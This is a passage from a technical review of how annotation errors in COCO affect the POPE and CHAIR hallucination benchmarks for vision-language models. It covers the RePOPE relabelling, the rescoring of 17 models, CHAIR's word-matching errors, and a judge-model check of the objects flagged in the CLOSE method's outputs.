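Suppose annotators overlook each object of a category with probability $q$, independently of the others. In an image with $n$ objects of that category, they overlook all of them with probability $q^n$. If $q$ is 13.1%, this probability is 13.1% for one chair, 1.7% for two and 0.2% for three. Real misses are not independent, because chairs at the back of a room are all small and often all half hidden, so the probability for two or three chairs is higher than $q^n$. The probability of overlooking every carrot in a large pile is still close to zero.

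Penquitt and colleagues do not report how many images gained a category, the number that matters for hallucination tests. Their results allow only a rough range. The 5,000 images have 400,000 image-level labels. At 3.5 categories per image, about 382,500 of these labels are "absent". If each of the 16,219 missing boxes were the only object of its category in its image, about 4.2% of the "absent" labels would be wrong. With the 2,685 boxes under the stricter rule, the share would be 0.7%. Both figures count every box as a new category for its image, which greatly overcounts books and carrots, but they leave out unlabelled objects among the misaligned boxes.

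At the 0.3% rate from POPE's random split, these images would have about 1,150 wrong labels, or one for every 14 missing boxes. If that is right, the great majority of the missing boxes have no effect on POPE.

Comparing each image's old and new category lists would give a direct count. The comparison would need the version that includes the accepted original boxes. Without them, some images would appear to lose a category only because the new annotators missed an object that COCO's annotators had found.

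#### Why wrong "yes" labels look rarer here

The 254 wrong categories are 0.7% of the original boxes. That count includes only boxes that closely overlap a new box with a different category, so it omits boxes drawn around something that belongs to no COCO category. Two other checks give higher figures. An expert who examined 200 random original labels found that six (3%) were certainly wrong, and the 1,020 rejected boxes are 2.8% of the original total.

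All three figures are well below the 9.3% of wrong "yes" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE. Part of the gap may come from "yes" labels based on human captions. Counting by category instead of by box also matters. If an image has nine correctly labelled people and one backpack labelled "suitcase", the error rate is 10% by box but 50% by category marked present. People make up 30% of COCO's original boxes in these images, so a rate per box gives them far more weight than POPE does, where "person" can fill at most one of an image's three "yes" questions.

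### How far detector rankings moved

Researchers have also asked whether better annotations change the ranking of object detectors, the models that COCO was built to test. Penquitt and colleagues cite an early attempt by Ma, Ushiku and Sagara, *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022), which re-annotated parts of the COCO and Open Images datasets to study how this affected detector performance.

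Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on COCO with both sets of labels. They measured average precision (AP), which rises when a detector finds more objects and places their boxes more accurately, and falls with false detections. For this comparison, the new labels included only objects that scored at least 80% for their category.

| Detector | AP, original labels | Rank | AP, new labels | Rank |
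|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 1 | 52.1 | 1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 2 | 47.2 | 3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 3 | 47.8 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 4 | 43.1 | 5 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 5 | 43.8 | 4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 6 | 28.6 | 6 |

Penquitt and colleagues call the rankings "largely stable", and only two neighbouring pairs of detectors changed places under the new labels. YOLOv8-L overtook RT-DETR-L, which had led by 0.7 points. YOLOv8-World went from 2.6 points behind Faster R-CNN to 0.7 ahead, a relative shift of more than three points.

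The rankings were much less stable on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes that Penquitt and colleagues also re-annotated. Three detectors fine-tuned on KITTI's original labels lost 39 to 51 points, while Grounding DINO gained 10 and rose from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned detectors had adapted to the original labels. KITTI is an extreme case, because its original annotators left objects unlabelled in regions marked "don't care". Still, it shows how much a model can gain from learning a dataset's labelling conventions, and VLMs trained on COCO may have the same kind of advantage.

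The stability of detector rankings on COCO is weak evidence that POPE rankings are stable too. The new labels lower AP mostly because they add small objects that detectors fail to find. Grounding DINO's AP fell from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects and rose slightly, from 72.6 to 72.9, on large ones. A detector loses recall for each newly labeled book it misses, even if it finds the others in the image. Missing boxes affect POPE only when they leave a whole category unlabeled in an image, so labeling more books where some are already labeled doesn't change a VLM's score.

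Detectors can also only partly replace human checking. Penquitt and colleagues tested whether Grounding DINO's detections could be used to find errors in COCO's original annotations. When they reviewed every detection that matched no original box, they found 98% of the errors, but only 2% of those detections pointed to an error. Keeping only detections above the best confidence cutoff raised that share to 38% but missed about half of the errors.

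## Relabelling POPE by hand

Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's stored answers against the photographs to find out how many are wrong, which a count of missing boxes does not show. Two people looked at all 500 images and agreed on a label for each object named in POPE's questions: "yes" if it is visible, "no" if it is not, and "ambiguous" if the answer is unclear. Neuhaus and Hein then replaced every stored answer that contradicted the new label, removed the ambiguous questions, and named the result RePOPE.

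In the table, the percentages are theirs, and the counts follow from the totals in their results. All three splits share the "yes" questions.

| POPE's questions | Label correct | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1,154 (76.9%) | 139 (9.3%) | 207 (13.8%) |
| "No", random | 1,476 (98.4%) | 5 (0.3%) | 19 (1.3%) |
| "No", popular | 1,395 (93.0%) | 39 (2.6%) | 66 (4.4%) |
| "No", adversarial | 1,358 (90.5%) | 33 (2.2%) | 109 (7.3%) |
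| "No", all splits | 4,229 (94.0%) | 77 (1.7%) | 194 (4.3%) |

Besides "motorcycle" for the scooter, the wrong "yes" labels include "broccoli" for parsley and "umbrella" for a kite carried over someone's shoulder. Missed objects are usually hard to see. COCO's annotators overlooked people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin stripe of carrot in a coleslaw.

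Ambiguous cases, such as whether a motorcycle counts as a "bicycle", are more common than wrong labels in both kinds of question. Neuhaus and Hein's decision to remove them therefore matters as much as their corrections.

### Rescoring 17 models

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 open-weight models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on both sets of labels. The table lists them from highest to lowest yes rate on POPE. F1 is the mean over the three splits, with the model's rank in brackets. The "MPO" versions had extra preference training.

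| Model | Yes rate on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8% (11) | 88.2% (17) | −6 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | −9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 53.8% | 89.4% (5) | 90.6% (15) | −10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | −8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) | −9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 49.7% | 89.3% (8) | 91.1% (13) | −5 |
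| Ovis2-2B | 49.3% | 89.4% (6) | 91.8% (9) | −3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 49.0% | 88.8% (10) | 91.1% (11) | −1 |
| Ovis2-1B | 48.7% | 88.8% (9) | 92.2% (6) | +3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | +2 |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | −1 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 43.7% | 86.9% (15) | 92.1% (7) | +8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | +10 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9% (13) | 92.8% (5) | +8 |
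| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | +10 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 40.7% | 86.6% (16) | 92.0% (8) | +8 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 40.2% | 85.7% (17) | 90.7% (14) | +3 |

All five models with a yes rate above 50% fell by at least six places, and all six with a yes rate below 45% rose. The noise formulas predict shifts in these directions when "yes" labels are wrong more often than "no" labels.

Relabelling barely changed the models' rankings by precision and recall, but their rankings by mean F1 on POPE and RePOPE are uncorrelated. Spearman's rank correlation between the two benchmarks, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.99 for precision, 0.97 for recall and 0.00 for mean F1.

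The F1 ranking is less stable because F1 combines precision and recall, which rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Cautious models lead on precision, while models that often answer "yes" lead on recall. Relabelling raised the recall of InternVL2.5-78B by ten points, from 83.1% to 93.4%, but that of InternVL2.5-26B by only five and a half, from 93.5% to 99.0%. The 26B model also lost more precision, 2.3 points against 0.3. The precision and recall rankings change little, but the combined shifts put the 78B model ahead of the 26B model on F1.

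The 26B model's original lead also came partly from the use of F1. On POPE, the two models made almost the same number of errors per split, on average 315 for the 26B model and 318 for the 78B model. F1 ignores correct "no" answers, so when two models make the same number of errors, the one with more correct "yes" answers scores higher. On RePOPE, the 26B model averages 227 errors per split and the 78B model averages 138.

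Relabelling changed the models' F1 ranking least on the adversarial split. The rank correlation between old and new labels is 0.70 on that split, compared with 0.28 on the random split and 0.14 on the popular one. The adversarial split already had enough difficult "no" questions to lower the scores of models that answer "yes" too readily, so correcting the labels had less effect. Its scores are therefore the most useful for researchers who have only the original POPE results.

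#### What happened to the false positives

On the random split, the number of false positives nearly doubled for most models. InternVL2.5-26B went from 60 to 111 and Ovis2-4B from 24 to 49. The added false positives come from the 139 questions about wrongly labelled objects, now answered "no". These questions make up only 9% of the "no" questions in the corrected split, but Neuhaus and Hein note that they account for about half of the false positives. Neuhaus and Hein conclude that the original random split may be too easy to measure hallucination reliably.

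On the adversarial split, every model's false positives fell by between 7% and 25%. The same 139 questions were added, but 142 others no longer counted as "no" questions because 33 were about missed objects and 109 were ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein think the fall is most likely due to the missed objects, but their tables suggest that the ambiguous questions contributed more. For all 17 models, dropping ambiguous questions removed more false positives than relabelling did. For InternVL2.5-26B, dropping them removed 71 to 90 false positives, while relabelling turned 24 to 29 into correct answers.

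### Dropping ambiguous questions and flipping wrong labels

Neuhaus and Hein do not score the two changes separately, but their appendix tables allow an estimate of each one's effect. On the random split, InternVL2.5-78B gave 1,258 "yes" answers in POPE and 1,123 on the questions that remained in RePOPE. The other 135 must have been answers to the 226 ambiguous questions that RePOPE dropped.

The 78B model had only 12 false positives on the original split, so at most 12 of its 135 "yes" answers to ambiguous questions were for the 19 that POPE labelled "no". It therefore said "yes" to 123 to 135 of the 207 ambiguous questions labelled "yes" (about 60% to 65%). The same reasoning gives 88% to 97% for InternVL2.5-26B. POPE counted every "no" to these 207 questions as a missed object, so dropping the questions removes 72 to 84 errors for the 78B model and only 6 to 25 for the 26B model.

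The table extends this calculation to mean F1. It gives ranges because the published counts don't determine the number of "yes" answers to the 19 ambiguous "no" questions on the random split. "Flipped only" corrects the wrong labels but keeps the ambiguous questions with their original labels. The last column uses only the questions on which POPE and the two labellers agree.

| Model | POPE | Ambiguous dropped only | Wrong labels flipped only | RePOPE (both) | Agreed questions only |
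|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 89.9–91.3% | 90.0–91.2% | 91.3% | 93.3–94.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 90.5–91.5% | 90.8–91.7% | 94.1% | 95.5–96.0% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 89.7–90.5% | 89.4–90.1% | 92.9% | 94.5–95.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 91.0–92.6% | 91.2–92.5% | 94.2% | 95.7–96.5% |

For InternVL2.5-78B and PaliGemma2-3B, each step accounts for roughly half of the gain. With only one of the two steps, the ranges for InternVL2.5-78B and InternVL2.5-26B overlap, so either model could be ahead. About half of the reshuffling thus comes from not scoring questions whose answer depends on a definition, which is reasonable but does not correct COCO's annotation errors.

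The last column better tests whether the reversal is real. Someone who disagrees with Neuhaus and Hein about the scooters and teddy bears can leave out every disputed question and still have more than 2,500 per split. On those remaining questions, InternVL2.5-78B and PaliGemma2-3B are both ahead of InternVL2.5-26B, wherever the true values fall within the ranges. The 26B model's first place on POPE therefore depended on the disputed questions.

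### How firm the new ranking is

The changes in rank make the differences in score look larger than they are. On POPE, the top 12 models are within 1.4 points of each other, so a small change in F1 can move a model ten places. RePOPE scores are more spread out, ranging from 88.2% to 94.2%, but the models in sixth to thirteenth place are still within 1.1 points of each other, and the top three are 0.1 points apart. On the adversarial split, one fewer false positive raises Ovis2-4B's F1 by about 0.04 points, so a 0.1-point lead amounts to two or three questions.

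Neuhaus and Hein give no confidence intervals. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for Ovis2-4B's adversarial F1 of 92.5% would be about ±1.1 points. Questions about the same image are not independent, which widens the interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because all models answer the same questions. Averaging over the three splits adds less information than averaging over three separate tests would, because the splits share their images and "yes" questions.

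The evidence therefore supports broad statements, for example that InternVL2.5-78B is better than InternVL2.5-26B at this task, but it does not establish that Ovis2-4B is better than Ovis2-8B or which of the mid-ranked models is best.

#### Unequal classes

Half of POPE's questions have "yes" as their stored answer. In RePOPE, the share is 41.8% on the random split, 43.7% on the popular split and 44.2% on the adversarial split. Neuhaus and Hein warn that this can bias accuracy, but it also affects F1. Because a larger share of the questions are about absent objects, the same false-positive rate produces more false positives and lower precision. This lowers F1 for models that often answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would get a mean F1 of about 60%, down from 66.7% on POPE.

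Recalculating F1 from each model's recall and false-positive rate, as if the classes were equal in size, removes the effect of the imbalance. InternVL2.5-78B's lead over InternVL2.5-26B then shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.7. The 26B model moves from 10th to 8th, the 78B model from 2nd to 3rd, and PaliGemma2-3B from 4th to 6th. The rank correlation with the original order rises from 0.00 to 0.30, so the imbalance exaggerates the reshuffling but does not cause most of it.

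#### One pair of labellers

Neuhaus and Hein do not report how often their two labellers disagreed before reaching a consensus, or whether the labellers could see POPE's original answers. Seeing those answers might have made the labellers more likely to accept doubtful ones. Penquitt and colleagues corrected their own annotations for this tendency.

Whether a label is "wrong" or "ambiguous" is also a matter of judgement. CHAIR's synonym list treats "scooter" as a word for a motorcycle, so another team might have called the scooter case ambiguous. They might also have doubted that a shred in coleslaw counts as a carrot.

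*DASH*, which Neuhaus and Hein co-wrote, provides the closest thing to a second check of these labels. It reports that, of PaliGemma's 137 false positives on POPE, 35 involved objects that were present and 31 were ambiguous. RePOPE's tables give PaliGemma-3B 138 false positives, of which at most 30 can involve objects that were present and at least 33 must be ambiguous. A few cases must have changed category between the two rounds, even though some of the same researchers took part in both. The differences are small, but they show that even the corrected labels are somewhat uncertain, and a fully independent team might disagree more.

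#### Reading the answers

Like label errors, the method used to read a model's answer can change F1 by as much as the models differ from one another. According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on the original adversarial split was 82.2% when code looked for "yes" or "no" in the generated text, but 76.1% when it compared the model's scores for two fixed tokens. This 6.1-point difference is as large as the spread of the 17 models on RePOPE. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, F1 was 85.2% with the text method and 66.67% with the two-token method, which is the F1 of a model that always answers "yes".

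Neuhaus and Hein do not describe how they extracted the answers. This matters little when comparing one model's scores before and after relabelling, but more when comparing their scores with those in other papers. The extraction method could also affect the ranking if it suited some models better than others.

### Rescorings from 2026

Later papers have applied the corrected labels to other models. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that researchers still use as a baseline. Its mean F1 was 85.8% on POPE and 90.6% on RePOPE. Neither figure covers every question, because Wang and Lai ran 8,910 of POPE's 9,000 questions, and 82 of RePOPE's random-split questions had no answer to score.

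The 4.8-point gain is close to those of the cautious models in Neuhaus and Hein's comparison. Among their 17 models, only the six with yes rates below 45% gained more. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B, as Wang and Lai ran it, also had a low yes rate.

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) rescored two models that can zoom in on parts of an image before answering, and reports accuracy rather than F1. The accuracy of one, the DeepEyes-7B agent, rose from 92.1% to 93.1% on the random split, from 85.5% to 87.6% on the popular split and from 81.8% to 84.2% on the adversarial split. Most of Neuhaus and Hein's models gained more accuracy, up to 5.6 points averaged over the splits. On the adversarial split in particular, most of the agent's errors remain errors under the corrected labels.

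Researchers have also begun to use RePOPE in place of the original labels. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the 27,000-question version of POPE to test a method for reducing hallucination, with RePOPE's labels for the COCO part. Its COCO scores are therefore not comparable with those in papers that use the original labels. Changing the labels alone shifts LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 score by nearly five points.

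Corrected labels do not make the test much harder. Neuhaus and Hein point out that many models already exceed 90% on both present and absent objects, and they recommend adding other tests, such as DASH-B, which has more difficult absent objects.

### Why missing boxes dominate in COCO but not in POPE

RePOPE appears to contradict the audits of COCO's annotations. Penquitt and colleagues found thousands of missing boxes and only a few hundred with the wrong category, while Neuhaus and Hein found that POPE's "yes" labels are wrong far more often than its "no" labels. The findings differ partly because most missing boxes belong to categories that already have a label in the same image, and partly because an error rate depends on the total number of labels it is divided by.

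An image in POPE has at least three labelled categories and around 75 unlabelled ones. If 0.3% of the unlabelled categories are present, the image has about 0.25 missed categories on average, or one for every four images. If 9.3% of the labelled categories are wrong, an image with three to six of them has about 0.3 to 0.6 wrong labels on average. The error rates differ by a factor of almost 30, but a typical image has between about as many and twice as many wrong labels as missed categories.

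POPE's questions cover three labelled and three unlabelled categories per image. They therefore include a large share of the categories that annotators labelled by mistake, but in the random split they include only about one in 25 of the categories that annotators missed.

The estimate of 0.25 missed categories per image is very uncertain because it is based on five errors among 1,500 questions. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.1% to 0.8%, which corresponds to between 0.08 and 0.58 missed categories per image. For images with COCO's average of 3.5 labelled categories, the annotators' recall would be between about 85% and 98%.

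Even this wide interval excludes the 99% recall that COCO's creators estimated. At that recall, 1,500 random "no" questions should include fewer than one missed object on average, and the probability of finding five or more would be below one in a thousand. The comparison is not quite fair, because POPE uses only images with several labelled objects, which tend to be more cluttered and give annotators more to overlook. RePOPE also counts barely visible objects, which the creators' estimate may leave out.

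Ambiguous categories are more common than missed ones. On the random split, 1.3% of the "no" questions were ambiguous. This equates to about one unlabelled category per image (95% interval 0.6 to 1.5) whose presence depends on how the category is defined.

These counts per image matter more for CHAIR than for POPE, because a POPE question covers one category, while a model describing an image can name any of the 75 or so that are unlabelled in that image. Across 500 images like POPE's, the estimate implies about 125 missed categories (range 40 to 290). If a model named one of them, CHAIR would count it as a hallucination unless one of the image's human captions also mentioned it.

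## Checking CHAIR's reported hallucinations against the images

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, described 500 COCO images, and CHAIR flagged 440 objects in its descriptions as hallucinated. Wang and Lai had another AI model check the images for these objects, and it confirmed 58 as absent.

Missing labels explain only some of the hallucinations that CHAIR reports wrongly. CHAIR's code also sometimes matches a word to the wrong category. For example, it reads "orange" in "an orange cat" as the fruit. COCO's labels correctly list no orange in the image, so CHAIR reports a hallucination even though the word only describes the cat's color. Fixing both kinds of error would require better word matching as well as more complete labels.

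### Earlier reports of the two faults

Kaul and colleagues give an example of faulty word matching from a description of a fruit shop with a display that is appealing to customers and inviting to shoppers. CHAIR's code maps "customers" and "shoppers" to "person" and records a hallucination, although the description does not place anyone in the shop. They also warn that CHAIR counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair, but according to Wang and Lai, the official code ignores "seat" when the caption also contains "toilet". Wang and Lai cite two other papers from 2024 that criticise this kind of literal matching: *ALOHa*, by Petryk, Chan and colleagues, and *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, by Feng, Tang and colleagues.

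Kaul and colleagues used human judgements to estimate how often CHAIR's code makes mistakes. They sampled 165 responses from 11 VLMs. CHAIR and their own test, THRONE, disagreed on two thirds of the sampled responses, and in these 111 of CHAIR's 477 judgements were wrong (23%), compared with 30 of THRONE's 376 (8%). Where the tests agreed, 4 of 157 judgements were wrong. The tests disagreed on 30% of all responses, which gives an estimated overall error rate of 8.8% for CHAIR and 4.3% for THRONE. The estimate for CHAIR is probably low, because it weights the two groups by their number of responses, and the responses on which the tests disagreed contain more objects. Weighting by the number of judgements gives about 11% for CHAIR and 4% for THRONE.

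They also had 71 false positives, taken from 90 responses, checked by hand, and classed 69 as hallucinations and two as confusions between similar objects. They reported only these two classes, so the result does not show whether any of the 69 objects were in the images but unlabelled.

In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) give examples of questionable labels from three COCO images they inspected while studying LLaVA's training data. In one image of a restaurant table, the annotators labelled a bowl but none of the four plates. Zhai and colleagues call this an annotation error, but "plate" is not one of COCO's 80 categories, so the omission does not affect CHAIR. Their other examples are labelled people who are hard to see, including passengers behind a train window and someone with only their knees visible. Neuhaus and Hein found that annotators had missed people behind glass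 in other images. Whether CHAIR accepts a correct mention of such a person can therefore depend on how thorough that image's annotators were.

### Words that do not name an object

Wang and Lai asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe each of the 500 images in detail, using up to 512 tokens. The descriptions averaged 318 words, and CHAIR flagged 57.8% of them. The count of 440 includes each category at most once per image, so repeated mentions of the same object do not increase it.

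Many of the 440 come from the way CHAIR's code reduces words to their base form. It turns "seated" into "seat", which the synonym list maps to chair, and "tied" into "tie", which is a COCO category. "Bearing" becomes "bear" in the same way. To remove such cases, Wang and Lai read each caption again with the same synonym list but stricter rules:

- Only nouns are reduced to their base form, so "seated" no longer becomes "seat".
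- "Orange" does not count as the fruit when it describes a colour.
- Objects in negations, such as "no dog", do not count.

The rules are based on captions for 1,600 other COCO images. On the test images, they remove 127 of the 440 objects. Of these, 80 are cases of "orange" used as a colour, 44 are words that are not nouns, two are in negations, and one fits none of the rules.

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, checked the rules by reading the sentences behind 232 removed items from all the runs with Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. It agreed with 228 of the removals. The other four came from descriptions of a single image that used the phrase "orange fruit", which could mean oranges or fruit that is orange. This check did not need the images because it only concerned what the sentences meant.

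### Looking for the other 313 objects

The remaining 313 objects had to be checked against the images. Wang and Lai pooled them with the flagged objects from runs of their own method, which gave 318 distinct pairs of image and category. They added 35 labelled objects as controls and shuffled the list. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every item twice, the second time in reverse order, without access to the COCO labels or the run each item came from. The five possible verdicts were that the object was absent, present or on a category boundary, that the word referred to something else, or that the case was unclear.

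| Result for Qwen3-VL-8B's flagged objects | Objects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by the word rules | 127 | 29% |
| Word refers to something else | 114 | 26% |
| Absent in both passes | 58 | 13% |
| Absent in one pass only | 41 | 9% |
| On a category boundary | 41 | 9% |
| Present in the image | 33 | 8% |
| Other disagreement or unclear | 26 | 6% |
| **Official count** | **440** | **100%** |

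Word matching accounts for more of the errors than missing labels do. The word rules missed 114 cases in which the code matched a noun to the wrong object, such as counting the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat. Adding the 127 cases that the rules caught brings the word-matching errors to 241 of the 440 objects (55%). Objects missing from the labels make up 8%, or 17% if ambiguous category boundaries also count as labelling problems. At most 125 of the 440 (28%) are real hallucinations, a figure that includes every doubtful item.

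The difference is larger for whole captions. CHAIR flagged 289 of the 500 captions (57.8%), but only 54 (10.8%) contained an object that the judge marked absent in both passes.

The 33 missed objects also provide a separate check on COCO's annotators. Qwen3-VL-8B named 1,212 of the objects in the reference sets, or 78.8%, so the sets held about 1,540 objects. Its captions also named the 33 objects that the sets lacked, so the sets' recall was at most about 98%, even though they include objects from human captions as well as the annotators' outlines. That limit is close to the upper end of the range that RePOPE's labels imply.

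#### How consistent the judgements were

The two passes agreed on 81.8% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. The judge never marked a control absent in both passes, but it marked two of the 35 controls absent in one pass. A single "absent" verdict is therefore weak evidence, which supports Wang and Lai's decision to confirm a hallucination only after two such verdicts.

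A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged a sample of 60 items again:

| Verdict of Claude Opus 5.5 | Items | Judged absent by Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Absent in both passes | 20 | 17 |
| Present or on a boundary in both passes | 20 | 0 |
| Word refers to something else, or passes disagree | 20 | 3 |

If these proportions hold for all 313 objects, about 76 are absent from the images. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it lies between the 58 objects that Claude Opus 5.5 marked absent twice and the 99 that it marked absent at least once.

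Both judges are Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. All 35 controls were labelled objects, so they measure only how often the judge overlooks an object that is there. The check had no control objects known to be absent, so it didn't measure how often the judge reports an object that isn't there. VLMs tend to invent objects that fit the scene, and a judge that did this would class some real hallucinations as missed objects. Claude Sonnet's agreement on the 20 present or boundary items makes this less likely, but people would need to look at the 33 missed objects to rule it out.

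### What remains as the method refuses more objects

Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, checks objects while the model writes its description. When the model first names an object from a category, CLOSE asks it separately whether that object is in the image. It combines the answer with a score based on the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. It then rejects the objects that seem most likely to be hallucinated, deletes their names and makes the model continue without them. A setting controls the share of objects it rejects.

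| | Original model | 20% refused | 28% refused | 35% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official count** | **440** | **192** | **160** | **137** |
| Removed by the word rules | 127 | 125 | 122 | 123 |
| **Left after the word rules** | **313** | **67** | **38** | **14** |
| Word refers to something else | 114 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Absent in both passes | 58 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Absent in one pass only | 41 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
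| On a category boundary | 41 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Present in the image | 33 | 25 | 18 | 9 |
| Other disagreement or unclear | 26 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

At the strictest setting, 124 of the 137 objects in the official count are word-matching errors. Nine are objects the annotations missed, and one is on a category boundary. Wang and Lai call all ten annotation misses. The remaining three could be hallucinations, but none was marked absent in both passes. If the model had not hallucinated any of these three, CHAIR would still flag almost 24% of its descriptions.

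The size of the improvement depends on the count:

| Reduction from the original model | 20% refused | 28% refused | 35% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 56% | 64% | 69% |
| Left after the word rules | 79% | 88% | 96% |
| Absent in at least one pass | 85% | 94% | 98% |
| Absent in both passes | 86% | 95% | 100% |

The official count understates the improvement because more than 120 word-matching errors remain at every setting. CLOSE finds objects using the same rules as the stricter count, so it never checks the word "seated".

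The reduction after the word rules is closer to the confirmed one, but partly for the wrong reason. This count falls by 246 between the original model and the mildest setting. Of these, 111 were words that referred to something else, and only 50 were confirmed hallucinations. When the model writes "vessel sink", CLOSE probably asks it whether there is a boat in the image, and deletes the correct word when the model answers no. CHAIR had counted that word as a hallucination, so deleting it improves the CHAIR score.

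CLOSE also removes missed objects. At the strictest setting, their number falls by 73%, from 33 to 9, while the number of correctly named objects that have a label falls by only 15%. Missed objects are often small or half hidden, so the model is probably less sure of them when asked. Leaving them out improves the method's CHAIR score.

Missed objects nevertheless make up a larger share of the objects left after the word rules, because the number of confirmed hallucinations falls faster. Their share is 11% for the original model, 37% at the mildest setting and 64% at the strictest, though the last figure is based on only 14 objects. The Bayes calculation predicts this pattern for models that rarely hallucinate.

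Wang and Lai also ran a simpler version that uses only the model's separate answers. At the strictest setting, its official count was 143, and the word rules left 21 objects. Thirteen of these were in the image, and two were absent in both passes. The two versions' official counts differ by six, but their confirmed hallucinations differ by only two, too few to show that the full method is better on these images.

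### Why the word rules barely matter for LLaVA-1.5-7B

Wang and Lai ran three other models on the same 500 images. The word rules remove more than a fifth of the official count for each Qwen model but only 2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Model | Official count | Removed by the word rules | Share removed | Words per caption | Removed per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 | 2% | 92 | 2.0 |
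| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 | 24% | 156 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 | 29% | 318 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 | 29% | 332 | 8.4 |

Longer descriptions contain more words for the code to misread, but Qwen3-VL-8B has 14 times as many of these errors as LLaVA-1.5-7B while writing only 3.5 times as many words. The rest of the difference comes from vocabulary. The Qwen models often use "orange" as a colour and describe people as "seated", while LLaVA-1.5-7B rarely does either. LLaVA may have learned to use words that match COCO's categories, because GPT-4 wrote its training descriptions from COCO's annotations.

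Caption length also affects CHAIR when the word matching is correct. Zhai and colleagues found that CHAIR flagged hallucinations in 1.4% of InstructBLIP's captions and 60.6% of those from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. Most of this gap came from caption length, since InstructBLIP named an average of 0.8 objects per caption and LLaVA named 7.6. When both models wrote about 108 words per image, in a test that used different images and had GPT-4 match the objects, the rates were 72% for InstructBLIP and 79% for LLaVA.

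The word rules also move Qwen3-VL-8B ahead of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Under the official count, CHAIR flags 50.0% of LLaVA's descriptions and 57.8% of Qwen's. With the word rules applied to the same descriptions, it flags 49.4% of LLaVA's and 46.0% of Qwen's.

Wang and Lai did not judge LLaVA-1.5-7B's remaining 422 objects against the images. Both models described the same images and named about the same number of labelled objects, so LLaVA could have named a similar number of missed and ambiguous ones. If it named 74, as Qwen3-VL-8B did, they would make up 18% of the 422. LLaVA could then have many more real hallucinations than Qwen3-VL-8B, but this is only a guess. At the strictest setting for LLaVA, where CLOSE refuses half of the objects, 13 remain after the word rules, and any number of them could be missed objects.

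### Errors that this check cannot find

The judge checked only objects that CHAIR had flagged, so it missed any hallucinations that matched a wrong COCO label. The true number of hallucinations could therefore be higher than the number confirmed.

The 35 controls give a rough idea of how many hallucinations CHAIR missed. The judge marked none of them absent in both passes, which is compatible with up to about 8% of the labels being wrong. If the controls are representative of the 1,212 objects that CHAIR accepted in the original model's descriptions, those objects could include anywhere from 0 to 100 hidden hallucinations, compared with the 58 confirmed ones. Wang and Lai included the controls to test the judge, and 35 are too few to measure the quality of the labels.

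CHAIR also does not count hallucinated objects outside COCO's 80 categories. In one kitchen scene, CLOSE rejected "toaster", "oven" and "microwave", and the model wrote "blender" instead. The scene had no blender, but the official hallucination count was zero.

Wang and Lai measured this effect for Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 images from AMBER, another hallucination test with its own labels. Claude Opus 5.5 checked every noun in the captions in two passes. When 35% of objects were refused, hallucinations within AMBER's vocabulary fell from 159 to zero, but those outside it rose from 153 to 210, so the total fell by a third. When CLOSE checked a much larger vocabulary, nine hallucinations remained, but the descriptions also contained 24% fewer real objects than the original model's. On COCO, no confirmed hallucinations remained at the strictest setting, but that result covers only the 80 categories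 and may hide a similar shift to other words.

The image check also covers only one captioning model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so the proportions may not apply to others. Word-matching errors made up 55% of its flagged objects, and that share depends heavily on how a model writes. The researchers who ran the check were evaluating their own method, CLOSE, but they hid the source of each item from the judge so that it could not favour CLOSE directly.

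## Comparing mitigation methods when labels are wrong

Relabelling POPE changed the ranking of unmodified models. It could also change the ranking of mitigation methods, whose scores often differ by only a point or two. This is especially likely if the methods change how often a model answers "yes".

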